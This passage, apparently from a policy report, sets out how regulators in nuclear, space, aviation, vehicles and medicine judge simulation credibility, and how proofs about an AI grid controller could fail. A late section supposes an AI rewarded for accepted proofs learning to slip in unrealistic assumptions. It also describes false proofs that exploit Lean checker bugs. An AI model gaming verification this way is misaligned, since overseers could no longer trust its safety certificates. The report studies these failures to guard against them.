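The 5% would also be far too high for a grid. In the nuclear rule it applies only after a pipe has broken, which is very rare, and the plant has a containment building in case the cooling fails. The grid AI would be in charge all the time. To support a blackout risk below one in a million per year by Wilks's method, again with 95% confidence, the developer would need about three million simulated years without a blackout. A computer might be able to simulate that many, but the developer would still have to show that the simulated years resemble real ones.

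### NASA's eleven factors

NASA wrote its standard for models after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current revision, the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), covers everything from design to flight operations and contains 43 requirements.

NASA's standard starts from the same two ideas as V&V 40, influence and consequence, but divides each into five levels. M15 leaves the company to fill in most of its matrix, whereas NASA assigns a colour to all 25 cells, although a programme may adjust them. Models in the six red cells are clear candidates for the full standard. For models in the nine yellow cells, managers and NASA's technical authority, the official who can approve departures from the standard, decide together whether to apply it. There is no strong reason to apply it to models in the ten green cells.

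NASA rates a model's influence by what other information is available. Influence is "controlling", the top level, if there are no data from the real system or a similar one and no other model. Credible results from a second model lower it by one level. To reach the second-lowest level, a programme needs some test data from the real system in its real environment. If a proof were the only evidence for the grid AI, the model behind it would fall in the worst red cell.

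The standard then grades the model on a scale from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4. Five factors concern the model's development: the origin of the data, verification, validation, technical review and process management. Six more concern a particular use of the model: its similarity to earlier uses, the origin of the inputs, the treatment of uncertainty, the sensitivity of the results, and again technical review and process management. The 2024 revision separated the two groups because one team may build a model that another team uses years later.

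Two of the factors would matter most for a world model.

| Level | Validation | Match with earlier uses |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every output agrees with measurements on the real system in its operating environment, across its whole range of operation | Within the validation domain and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | All important outputs agree with measurements on the real system in a representative environment, across much of the range | Within the range that verification covered, with minor differences from earlier uses |
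| 2 | Some important outputs agree with measurements on a similar system | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences |
| 1 | The concept behind the model is sound and fits the problem | Suitable type and purpose, but a first use or a major departure |

A power company's grid simulator might reach level 3 for validation after years of comparison with recorded faults. The first time someone used it to approve an AI controller, it would still get level 1 for similarity to earlier uses. This seems right, because the AI may push the grid into unfamiliar states.

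NASA warns against combining the factors into a total, so strong paperwork cannot make up for weak validation. A simulation must meet every condition of a level to reach it.

In the validation grades, agreement requires at least that the range of the model's predictions overlaps the range of the measurements. A wide range of predictions overlaps almost any measurements, so a developer could make agreement easier by reporting more uncertainty. The programme is supposed to prevent this by defining in advance what counts as favourable agreement. For levels 2 to 4, the model can also be compared with a more detailed model that has itself reached that level, so it can reach a high level without any direct comparison with the real system.

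The standard lets each programme choose the minimum level a decision requires, subject to the technical authority's approval. Technical reviews are optional, but a model without an independent one cannot score above 2 for review, and level 4 requires the reviewers to reproduce the results themselves. Reports to decision makers should include dissenting technical opinions.

NASA's scale grades the results and the rigour of the process, on the premise that more rigour generally brings more credibility. Slides on the first version from NASA (2010) quote NASA's statement that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility". In 2008, five of NASA's ten centres declined to agree to the standard.

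### When analysis can replace an aircraft test

Aviation regulators accept analysis mainly as an extension of earlier tests, a practice engineers call certification by analysis. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer use structural analysis to show that a large aircraft is strong enough only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. Otherwise the manufacturer has to test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching rule, and its guidance calls for more testing of new structures than of those that resemble earlier designs.

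The rule for seats works the same way. A manufacturer must crash-test each type of seat or show by rational analysis, based on crash tests of a similar seat, that it would pass. A validated simulation may be enough if the manufacturer only changes the armrest of a seat that has passed, but an entirely new design requires crash tests of real seats.

An Airbus test shows why the regulators are careful. In 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 until it broke. The wing had to hold 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, but it broke at about 1.45 times. Airbus had decades of experience and excellent models, and the shortfall of about 3% would be a very small error for a simulation, but it was larger than the wing's design margin. Airbus strengthened the wing, and both agencies certified the aircraft that December.

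The FAA sets numerical tolerances for the flight simulators in which pilots train. In a normal take-off, for instance, the simulated airspeed has to stay within 3 knots of flight-test data, and the pitch angle within 1.5 degrees. The FAA can be this precise because the real aircraft has flown the same manoeuvre with instruments on board.

The first AI to run a regional grid would not be similar to any system already tested. By aviation's reasoning, its developer would have to start with physical trials, perhaps on an island grid or with human operators ready to take over, and only then use analysis, including proofs, to extend the results.

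### Virtual tests of driverless vehicles

The EU has approved driverless vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022. Manufacturers may do part of the testing in simulation, and an annex sets out how they must show that the simulation is credible. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the assessment covers how the models are managed, the team's expertise, how the models and their limits are described, where the data comes from, and verification, validation and uncertainty.

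The annex resembles NASA's standard and has the same three classes of model: those that clearly need a full assessment, those where the assessor decides, and those that need none. It goes further than the 95/95 method because the manufacturer has to quantify uncertainty in the model's structure as well as in its inputs, for example by comparing different modelling approaches. This comparison could catch an error that only one approach makes, but it would miss one they share, such as assuming that drivers always stop at red lights. If the results are uncertain, the manufacturer has to add safety margins.

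The manufacturer decides how closely the simulation must match reality and has to justify that tolerance for the purpose of the test. It also chooses the validation scenarios, which should cover as much of the vehicle's operating conditions as possible. The approval authority assesses the documents and may, but need not, run physical tests of the complete simulation tool. The authority may not substitute its own judgement for the manufacturer's on the expertise of the manufacturer's modelling team.

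Two other rules limit the damage if an approved simulation turns out to be wrong. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and show every year that on-road performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. The EU also caps most driverless models at 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began lifting the cap in March, starting with automated valet parking at speeds up to 30 km/h. For that use, the approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria.

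In June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum produced two texts with aligned technical content because countries belong to two different treaties. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a record of the proceedings, shows that the Global Technical Regulation passed on 24 June with votes from the United States, China, the EU and nine others, while three countries abstained.

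The second text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months (by the end of January 2027).

The UN rules depend less on fixed tests than most vehicle regulations do. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on pass/fail criteria (minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. A late amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

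Assessors look at simulation, track tests and road tests together. Foretellix, a vendor of testing software, interprets the regulation in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* to mean that evidence from one of these can close a gap in another. This is sensible for ordinary traffic, but road tests will seldom provide much evidence about very rare events, so most of it has to come from simulation.

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, and an explanatory note from the European Commission, again on GlobalAutoRegs, allows these to be virtual if they stay within the simulation tools' capabilities. If the assessor uses the manufacturer's own tools, such a test can reveal bad vehicle behaviour but not errors in the simulation. Much will depend on the official guidance on what evidence to expect. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical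 Regulation* (2026), that guidance was still a draft in the spring, and the drafters planned to restructure it for a meeting in September.

### Credible parts and doubtful assemblies

A simulation can lack credibility even when each of its parts is credible. A driverless car's simulation combines separate models of the road, the sensors, the brakes and other drivers, often from different suppliers. A world model of a power grid would similarly combine models of generators, lines, weather and customers.

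Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* that combining credible models does not guarantee a credible simulation. Errors that are acceptable in each model can add up to an unacceptable error in the whole. The team, from a French research institute and companies including Renault and Stellantis, reviewed five approaches, including NASA's standard and the EU regulation. They found that all five were designed for single models and lack a systematic way to work out how errors pass from one model to the next, or what new behaviour appears when models interact.

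Feedback makes this worse. Suppose a disturbance on the grid swings back and forth between two regions, and the assembled model predicts that each swing will be 0.98 times the size of the last. After a hundred swings, the predicted disturbance has shrunk to about 13% of its original size. Now suppose the model of each region understates the response by 2%, which might be well within tolerance. The true factor is then $0.98 \times 1.02 \times 1.02 \approx 1.02$, and after a hundred swings the real disturbance is about seven times its original size. The assembled model therefore predicts a stable grid when the real one is unstable, even though each regional model is accurate to 2%.

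Barbedienne and colleagues looked for methods to measure how much a submodel influences a simulation's final answer. Sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs and records the output, measures the influence of single parameters but not of a whole submodel. Statistical methods that look for correlations between the submodels' signals need only one run, but they detect only linear relationships. Researchers who study neural networks sometimes remove a part to see what changes, but removing the generator model from a grid simulation leaves the line model without inputs. Barbedienne and colleagues suggest replacing a submodel with a cruder version and measuring how much the final answer changes. They present this as an idea to develop and conclude that no adequate method exists yet.

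The review's criticism applies more to some regimes than to others. The EU annex lets a manufacturer validate subsystems, the integrated system or both, so validating only the parts is apparently allowed. A model can earn NASA's higher levels through measurements on the real system, which would also test the assembly, or through comparison with a more detailed model, which might not. The nuclear process, which the review does not cover, addresses the problem most directly, because experiments on a miniature cooling system show whether the equations work together. These tests compare the whole model with a whole physical system rather than calculating the assembly's credibility from that of its parts. According to the review, such data are often unavailable, particularly early in a design. A grid regulator should therefore insist on recordings of large disturbances that involved many parts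 of the network at once, and should not accept validation of individual components as a substitute.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

None of these regimes quantifies the probability that the model is wrong. The nuclear 95/95 criterion comes closest, but it assumes that the model's form is correct. The regimes differ more in who sets the threshold and how much real-world evidence they require.

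| Regime | Who sets the threshold | Is it numerical? | Real-world data required | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (NRC) | The regulator | Yes: physical limits such as 1,204°C, which best-estimate models must meet at 95/95 | Experiments on single processes and on scaled-down systems | NRC staff, with advice from an independent committee |
| Space (NASA) | Each programme, with approval from the technical authority | Only as levels from 0 to 4, with no fixed minimum | Depends on the level chosen | The programme, with independent reviewers for the higher levels |
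| Aviation (FAA and EASA) | The regulator | Yes for the load an aircraft must bear; mostly case by case for the accuracy of the analysis | Tests of the same or a similar structure | The FAA or EASA |
| Roads (EU) | The manufacturer, which must justify it; the authority for valet parking | No fixed figure for the accuracy of the simulation | Comparison with real driving, across as much of the operating conditions as possible | A national approval authority, which may run physical tests |
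| Roads (UN) | Largely the manufacturer, through its safety case | Few pass/fail criteria | Track and road tests, which assessors judge together with simulation | The approval authority or another assessor, depending on the country |

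## Evidence that the model and the proof are free of errors

Even if a simulation's equations describe the world perfectly, its results can be wrong because the code contains a mistake or the computer solves the equations inaccurately. A guaranteed safe AI system adds a proof, which must also be free of errors and be about the right model.

Test problems with known answers can reveal mistakes in the code. To estimate the numerical error that comes from dividing time into steps, an engineer runs the same simulation again with steps half as long. In many methods the error shrinks with the square of the step, so halving the step leaves a quarter of the error. If $V_h$ is the peak voltage that the simulation gives with steps of length $h$, the exact solution of the equations is roughly

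$$V \approx V_{h/2} + \frac{V_{h/2} - V_h}{3}$$

Suppose a simulation gives a peak of 416 kilovolts with steps of 10 milliseconds and 419 with steps of 5 milliseconds. The equations then predict about 420. If generators disconnect at 418, the first run shows a stable grid, although the model predicts that the generators will disconnect.

### The loss of Sleipner A

In 1991 a numerical error helped destroy Sleipner A, a gas platform meant to stand in the North Sea on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August its builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare it for the deck. A wall cracked, and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank within 18 minutes. Everyone on board escaped, but the loss came to about $700 million.

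The builder's engineers had calculated the forces by dividing the base into 23,000 small blocks, called finite elements, and solving the equations approximately for each. The platform's owner, the Norwegian state oil company Statoil, investigated and found that the calculated shear forces, which push neighbouring parts of a wall in opposite directions, were only 53% of the correct values in the area that failed, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991). That is an underestimate of 47%. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which drew on internal reports and interviews, puts it at about 43%.

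SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil, blamed the failure on the numerical error combined with poorly anchored steel reinforcement. Statoil's investigators thought that even correctly calculated forces would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed a separate analysis.

The engineers also overestimated the wall's strength. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM*, explain that the wall had to withstand the pressure of 70 metres of water, or 105 metres with the normal safety margin. The design rules predicted failure at 120 metres, but the wall failed at about 65. After the accident, Collins and Vecchio ran a more realistic analysis, which predicted failure at 62 metres.

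The design software was supposed to identify the critical places, which engineers could then check by hand. Because it underestimated the load and overestimated the strength, it missed the ends of the walls that failed. Since the engineers used the model to choose which places to check, they were least likely to check where it was most wrong. Statoil found that the engineers had made few independent evaluations of the results, and the formal quality assurance also missed the errors.

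People still disagree about whether the engineers should have noticed. A professor of marine engineering told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the numbers could not be right. Wackers thinks the error looks obvious only in hindsight. The engineers used an accepted method, and they had no exact rule for which shapes of element were too distorted to give accurate results. If Wackers is right, the case for an independent calculation is even stronger, because careful people following normal practice can miss an error of this size.

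Statoil needed a replacement quickly, and finding every flaw in the software would have taken too long. Engineers successfully designed the new base by hand, using methods from before computers, and had built most of it by the time the new computer results arrived. For the grid AI, a second team could recalculate some of the voltages with different software, including in places that are safe according to the developer's model.

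A formal proof accounts for numerical error if the theorem is about the grid's equations and the verifier strictly bounds rounding and step errors. If the theorem is instead about what the simulator computes, any numerical error in the simulator becomes part of the world model, and the proof will hold for the simulator's incorrect voltages rather than the ones the equations give.

### What a proof leaves to trust

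To get from a real grid to a proof certificate, engineers first describe the grid in words, diagrams and data. Someone then translates the description into a formal model and a formal specification, and the verifier proves a theorem about them. The proof checker examines only the last step. No program can fully check the translation, because the original description is not in a formal language.

Suppose the engineers' notes describe a battery that can deliver 100 megawatts for an hour. The person writing the formal model includes the 100 megawatts but forgets the one-hour limit. The verifier might then prove, with every step correct, that the grid survives a windless week, because the battery in the model never runs out.

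A formal model can also contradict itself, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. If one line of the model requires demand to be above 5,000 megawatts at noon and another requires it below 4,000, a verifier can prove both that the grid never has a blackout and that it always has one. A simple test is to run the verifier on an absurd claim, such as that customers keep their power after the AI disconnects every power station. If the verifier proves the claim, the model or the specification is wrong.

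A proof's trusted computing base is everything that must be correct for the proof to hold in practice, including the specification, the checker and the hardware. One of the best-described examples is that of seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code and a proof of about 480,000 lines.

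seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the kernel's developers take for granted. They assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that the hardware behaves as their formal model predicts and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory.

The proof that secrets do not leak relies on an assumption known to be false, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The model leaves out timing, and an attacker may be able to learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof is still valid, but it rules out only leaks through the channels in the model. A grid developer should also state openly which assumptions are known to be false.

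The seL4 developers also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that their proof checker works. They worry much less about these than about the hardware and low-level code.

### Bugs in verified software

The record of verified software suggests they are right about where to worry. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested eleven compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If they differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 bugs.

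One of the eleven, CompCert, came with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six bugs in a part the proof did not cover, each of which made CompCert silently produce wrong code. Two more bugs came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the real instruction has only 16 bits for that number, so it cannot go below −32,768. The formal model had left out this limit, so the proof was correct for a processor slightly different from the real one. Another tool caught the mistake before it did any harm, but proofs about world models face the same problem on a larger scale.

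Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle part of CompCert after about six years of processor time, though they found bugs in the same part of all the other compilers they tested.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep data consistent across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and built a tool that imitates network and disk problems, for example by duplicating messages.

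| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | Possible equivalent for the grid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Chapar assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages | The world model assumes that every voltage reading arrives once and on time |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool reported that the program had passed | The developer's software records a crashed verifier as a successful proof |
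| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet still passed after Fonseca and colleagues switched off its protection against duplicate requests | The proof still passes after someone removes the controller's protection against overvoltage |
| The verified protocols | 0 | None | None |

The protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, are the hardest part to get right. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching three verified prototypes for bugs, including protocol bugs, and found none in the protocols. They also sampled 555 bugs reported over a year in four unverified systems, and 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, the proofs seem to have worked very well for what they covered.

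The developers confirmed all the problems, but IronFleet's developers did not consider one of them a bug. They had known that their specification allowed a request to be carried out twice. Fonseca and colleagues considered this a bug because programs that use such a system generally expect each request to be carried out at most once. The proof could not settle a similar disagreement between a grid operator and a developer about what "no blackout" means.

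Most of these bugs were easy to find once someone knew where to look. The faulty components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, and a testing toolkit that Fonseca and colleagues built could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of its methods is to break the verified program deliberately and see whether the proof fails. This would also be a good test for the grid AI. The tester could make the controller ignore a voltage alarm. If the verifier still proved that there would be no blackout, then either the alarm is unnecessary or the model or specification is incomplete.

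A more recent test had a similar outcome. In April 2026, someone found two bugs while testing lean-zip, a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs. A commenter in the online discussion *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026) quoted the tester's conclusion that both bugs lay outside the proofs. One came from a missing specification and the other from the software that runs the program.

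DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested verified software against hackers in its HACMS programme. Researchers rebuilt much of the software of a small quadcopter and of a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Before the rebuild, professional hackers had taken control of the quadcopter in flight. Afterwards, the hackers had six weeks and the complete source code, but could not break into either aircraft remotely. They failed even when the researchers gave them full control of one unverified part of the onboard computer, which seL4 kept separate from the flight controls.

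Fisher and colleagues, some of whom worked at DARPA, say the significance of these results is hard to overstate. The results are impressive, but the rules excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware was correct. One proof guaranteed that the quadcopter would act on any valid command that reached it, which does not help if an enemy jams the radio. The guarantees were also about software, such as a kernel, whose designers can decide how it should behave. A grid model has far more assumptions that could be wrong, because it depends on things nobody can decide, such as how customers will use electricity in a heatwave.

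### When AI writes the proof

The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took 11 person-years, on top of two to build the kernel and nine to improve the proof tools. AI has greatly reduced the labor such proofs require. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that in 2026 dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote a complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had taken more than three centuries to find the first proof of this theorem.

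In ARIA's revised thesis, Ammann expected proofs that are easy to produce to shift trust onto the specifications and assumptions. Such proofs may also make those assumptions worse. People who spend years on a proof have to study the system closely and are likely to notice if the specification is odd. An AI can deliver the proof without any person having studied the system that closely.

When proofs take little effort, a developer can also more easily search for a model that makes the proof succeed. If the verifier cannot prove that the grid AI prevents blackouts, the developer can drop the worst storms from the model and try again. After fifty attempts, the developer may have a valid proof about a region with much calmer weather than the real one. The regulator could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to register the model and specification before looking for a proof, and to report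 every later change. M15 similarly recommends that companies using drug models set their criteria before running the analysis.

The proof also has to be about the AI that will run the grid. ARIA's thesis notes that someone who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question. If the developer retrains the grid AI after the proof, the certificate may not apply to the retrained version.

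Proof checkers need more attention than they did when only people wrote proofs. People and AI systems write machine-checked mathematics in the programming language Lean, whose kernel checks each proof. On 22 July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that could make the system accept any theorem, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug did not affect the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

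The next bug did affect it. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited another kernel bug. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers as saying they fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a report on 28 July. The independent checker nanoda did not have the same bug, but Lean (2026) warned that a single false proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in nanoda. Kumar had demonstrated such an attack.

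*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) showed Lean accepting a very short, meaningless proof of Fermat's theorem. The flaw was outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text. The company's researchers found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

These bugs do not make machine-checked proofs unreliable in general, because people found and fixed them quickly, and someone trying to write a correct proof is unlikely to trigger one by accident. But the seL4 developers' relaxed view of checkers suits only proofs by people who want them to be right. For the grid AI, the regulator should run the certificate through at least two independent checkers, and run it again whenever someone fixes a bug in one of them. These extra checks would take little computation.

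### Whether AI-written models need stricter checks

The strongest reason to be stricter with AI-written models is that the AI may be under pressure to make the proof succeed. If a developer rewards an AI for every proof the checker accepts, the AI may learn that a slightly unrealistic assumption makes the job easier, even if it is not hostile. Fonseca and colleagues noted in 2017 that correct verification tools matter even more if the programmer is an adversary, and a regulator that cannot rule out that an AI is adversarial should check its work with that possibility in mind.

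AI-written models may also share mistakes. Comparing independent versions works well when their errors differ, and Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. But they mention an earlier experiment in which separately written versions of a program shared many errors. Two grid models from the same AI are probably much less independent than two compilers from different teams. If the AI misunderstands how a type of generator responds to high voltage, it may repeat the error in the model, the specification and the tests.

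Human authorship is poor evidence of quality. People made the errors in Sleipner A, and their formal quality assurance missed them. Nor does the validity of a proof depend on who wrote it. A rule that applied only to AI-written models would also be hard to enforce, since engineers increasingly write models with AI help. And AI makes many checks easier. The same kind of system that writes a world model can look for contradictions in it, introduce many different faults into the controller to see whether the proof fails, or write a second model for comparison.

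On balance, an AI-written model should have to be as credible as an established one, but it may need more evidence to get there. A grid model that engineers have used for twenty years has people who can explain its assumptions and many users who would have complained about obvious errors, while a model that an AI wrote last week has neither. Although nobody needs to read the proof itself, the developer should make up for this lack by having outside power engineers read every assumption and the whole specification, and a separate team look for cases where they fail.

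An expert audit works only if the assumptions are short and clear enough for people to read. If an AI produces a world model with a million lines of assumptions, an audit provides little evidence, and the regulator should treat the model much like the black-box simulators at level 1 of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposed scale. Its credibility would then depend almost entirely on how well it predicts measurements on the real grid.

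## Evidence from comparing the model with the world

Engineers can find out whether a bug-free simulator predicts the right voltages only by comparing its predictions with measurements from a real grid. How much a regulator learns from this comparison depends on how the engineers design it.

### How to design a validation study

Engineers first choose a comparator, the real-world data they will validate the model against. For the grid AI, the most relevant data are recordings of past faults in the same region. But nobody controlled the conditions during those faults, and the instruments may not have recorded important data, such as how much power rooftop solar panels were producing. On a test bench, engineers know the conditions exactly, but they can test only a generator or a transformer, not a whole regional grid. A good study would use both fault recordings and bench tests.

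The engineers then use part of the data to calibrate, or tune, the model and keep the rest for validation. They should split the recordings by event. If they calibrated on the odd seconds of a storm and validated on the even seconds, the model could do well simply because neighbouring seconds are alike.

Next they need an acceptance limit, the largest disagreement they will tolerate, and this should come from the decision. Suppose the developer has proved that the voltage in the model never exceeds 432 kilovolts, and generators disconnect at 440. The model may then understate a peak by at most 8 kilovolts. If the instruments are accurate to within 2, the measured understatement must be no more than 6. Now suppose the engineers compare the model with five faults that they did not use for calibration:

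| Fault | Measured peak (kV) | Predicted peak (kV) | Error (kV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line trip in spring | 412 | 413 | +1 |
| Line trip in summer | 415 | 414 | −1 |
| Loss of a transformer | 409 | 411 | +2 |
| Line trip at night | 418 | 417 | −1 |
| Storm that cut three lines | 431 | 424 | −7 |

A common measure of agreement is the root-mean-square error. The engineer squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root:

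$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 7^2}{5}} \approx 3.3 \text{ kV}$$

The model passes comfortably by this measure. If the limit applies to each fault separately, it fails, because it understated the storm by 7 kilovolts. The correlation between prediction and measurement is 0.996, where 1 is perfect. But correlation measures only how closely the predictions rise and fall with the measurements, so a model can understate every large peak and still score well.

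An engineer who has already seen the table could choose whichever measure gives the preferred answer, so the plan has to name both the measure and the limit before anyone makes the comparison.

### Three medical models

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and too much can lower their blood sugar enough to kill them. An artificial pancreas measures blood sugar continuously and calculates how much insulin to pump. Developers used to test the control software on animals before trying it on people. In January 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for those animal trials.

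The simulator had 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues compared this population with real patients in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). They checked whether insulin lowered the virtual patients' blood sugar by a realistic range of amounts, and whether the simulator could reproduce glucose curves from clinical studies, including one in which researchers deliberately lowered adults' blood sugar.

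The acceptance only allowed software that did well on the virtual patients to go on to a human trial under medical supervision. The simulator was also being compared with animal testing, which is a modest standard because an animal's metabolism is only a rough guide to a person's.

Five years later the developers had to improve how the model handled low blood sugar, its most dangerous range. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (2014) that newer data had shown how the effect of insulin changes when blood sugar is low. They revised that part of the model and added glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. The simulator the FDA had accepted was therefore crudest about the event that an artificial pancreas most needs to avoid. This did not make the FDA's decision wrong, since doctors watched the patients in the trials that followed, but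 that simulator would have been a poor basis for a proof that blood sugar never falls too low.

FDA scientists tested whether a simulation could reproduce a whole clinical trial. Their project, VICTRE, imitated a human trial of about 400 women that compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles. Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) simulated 2,986 women and their scans, and used computer programs instead of radiologists to read the images (*Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography Using an In Silico Imaging Trial*).

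Both trials measured the probability that a reader finds a random image with a lesion more suspicious than a random image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The table shows how much that probability changed with tomosynthesis.

| Type of lesion | Simulated trial | Human trial |
|---|---|---|
| Masses | +0.090 | +0.065 |
| Calcifications (small calcium deposits) | +0.027 | −0.047 |

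Badano and colleagues considered the results consistent because tomosynthesis did better overall in the simulation and helped more with masses than with calcifications in both trials. That is reasonable for deciding which method to prefer overall. For calcifications, however, the simulation predicted a small gain, while the human trial showed a loss. The gap of 0.074 between them is more than twice the human trial's standard error of 0.032. The human result was uncertain, and chance could explain the loss. A larger simulation would not resolve the disagreement, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human data.

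A more recent study, *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation* (Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues, 2026), follows the FDA's framework closely. Some ventilators have software that automatically reduces breathing support as a patient recovers. The study assesses a simulated patient on which developers could test such software before trying it on people. Hennigs and colleagues rate the model risk as medium-low because other tests would follow and the simulation alone could not harm a patient.

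They accepted a prediction if it fell within a 90% confidence interval or if its average error was at most 10%. The model met one of these limits in all five comparisons with published data. A third rule allowed "a well-reasoned justification" where the numerical limits did not apply. None of the five comparisons needed it, but a rule like that would let a determined applicant get almost any prediction accepted.

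Hennigs and colleagues also had recordings from four ventilated patients. They calibrated the model on one stretch of each recording, fixed the parameters and predicted a later stretch. For their reference patient, the root-mean-square error in lung volume was 42 millilitres on the later stretch, almost the same as on the calibration data. Without calibration to that patient, it was 131 millilitres. The lung volumes used for comparison were also partly calculated, because the sensors measured airflow and the team worked out the volume from it after correcting for leaks.

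The error was largest, at 118 millilitres, for a patient whose ventilator pressure changed during the later stretch. One patient is weak evidence, but automatic ventilators change the pressure all the time, so this patient's case may be the closest to the intended use. A grid model could similarly predict well while operators leave the controls alone but badly once an AI keeps adjusting them.

The team also rated its evidence on 79 criteria, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good), and the average was 2.15. The evidence was weakest for the test on four patients, which averaged 1.58, and strongest for the model's plausibility, which rested on published work and expert opinion and averaged 3.29. Hennigs and colleagues acknowledge that the patient evidence is weak, and they use the scores only as a supplement. They conclude that the model is suitable for early tests, but that they must finish verifying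 the code before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission.

### Robots inside learned world models

The three medical models use equations that people wrote, but many learned world models for robots generate video. Given a camera image and the robot's next movement, the model predicts the next image. The AI that controls the robot, called the policy, responds to that image with another movement. To validate the model, researchers run the same policies in the model and on real robots, and compare how often they succeed at tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl.

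*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) reports one of the largest comparisons. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) report almost perfect correlations with real performance. *PlayWorld* (2026), *Physical Canvas* (2026) and *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describe smaller tests.

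| Study | Size of the comparison | Correlation with real performance | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 policies and 5 tasks; over 1,600 real trials in the whole study | Strong; 0.86 for one policy under changed conditions | Success rates too low; objects sometimes appear from nowhere |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies; 4,186 simulated runs against a leaderboard of real robots | 0.989 | Objects can disappear, so the scoring gives credit for progress before the error |
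| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, each in the same 90 sessions | 0.983 | The model received each policy's actions as a sequence, so its errors could not mislead the policy |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy | 0.877 | The model sometimes imagined successes |
| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies and 4 tasks, with 3 batches of 20 scenes for each pair | 0.885 on average | Only 0.602 without extra training on the physical state |
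| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 policies and 3 tasks, with 5 real and 11 simulated runs for each pair | Higher than for an earlier model | Tasks were easier in the model than in reality |

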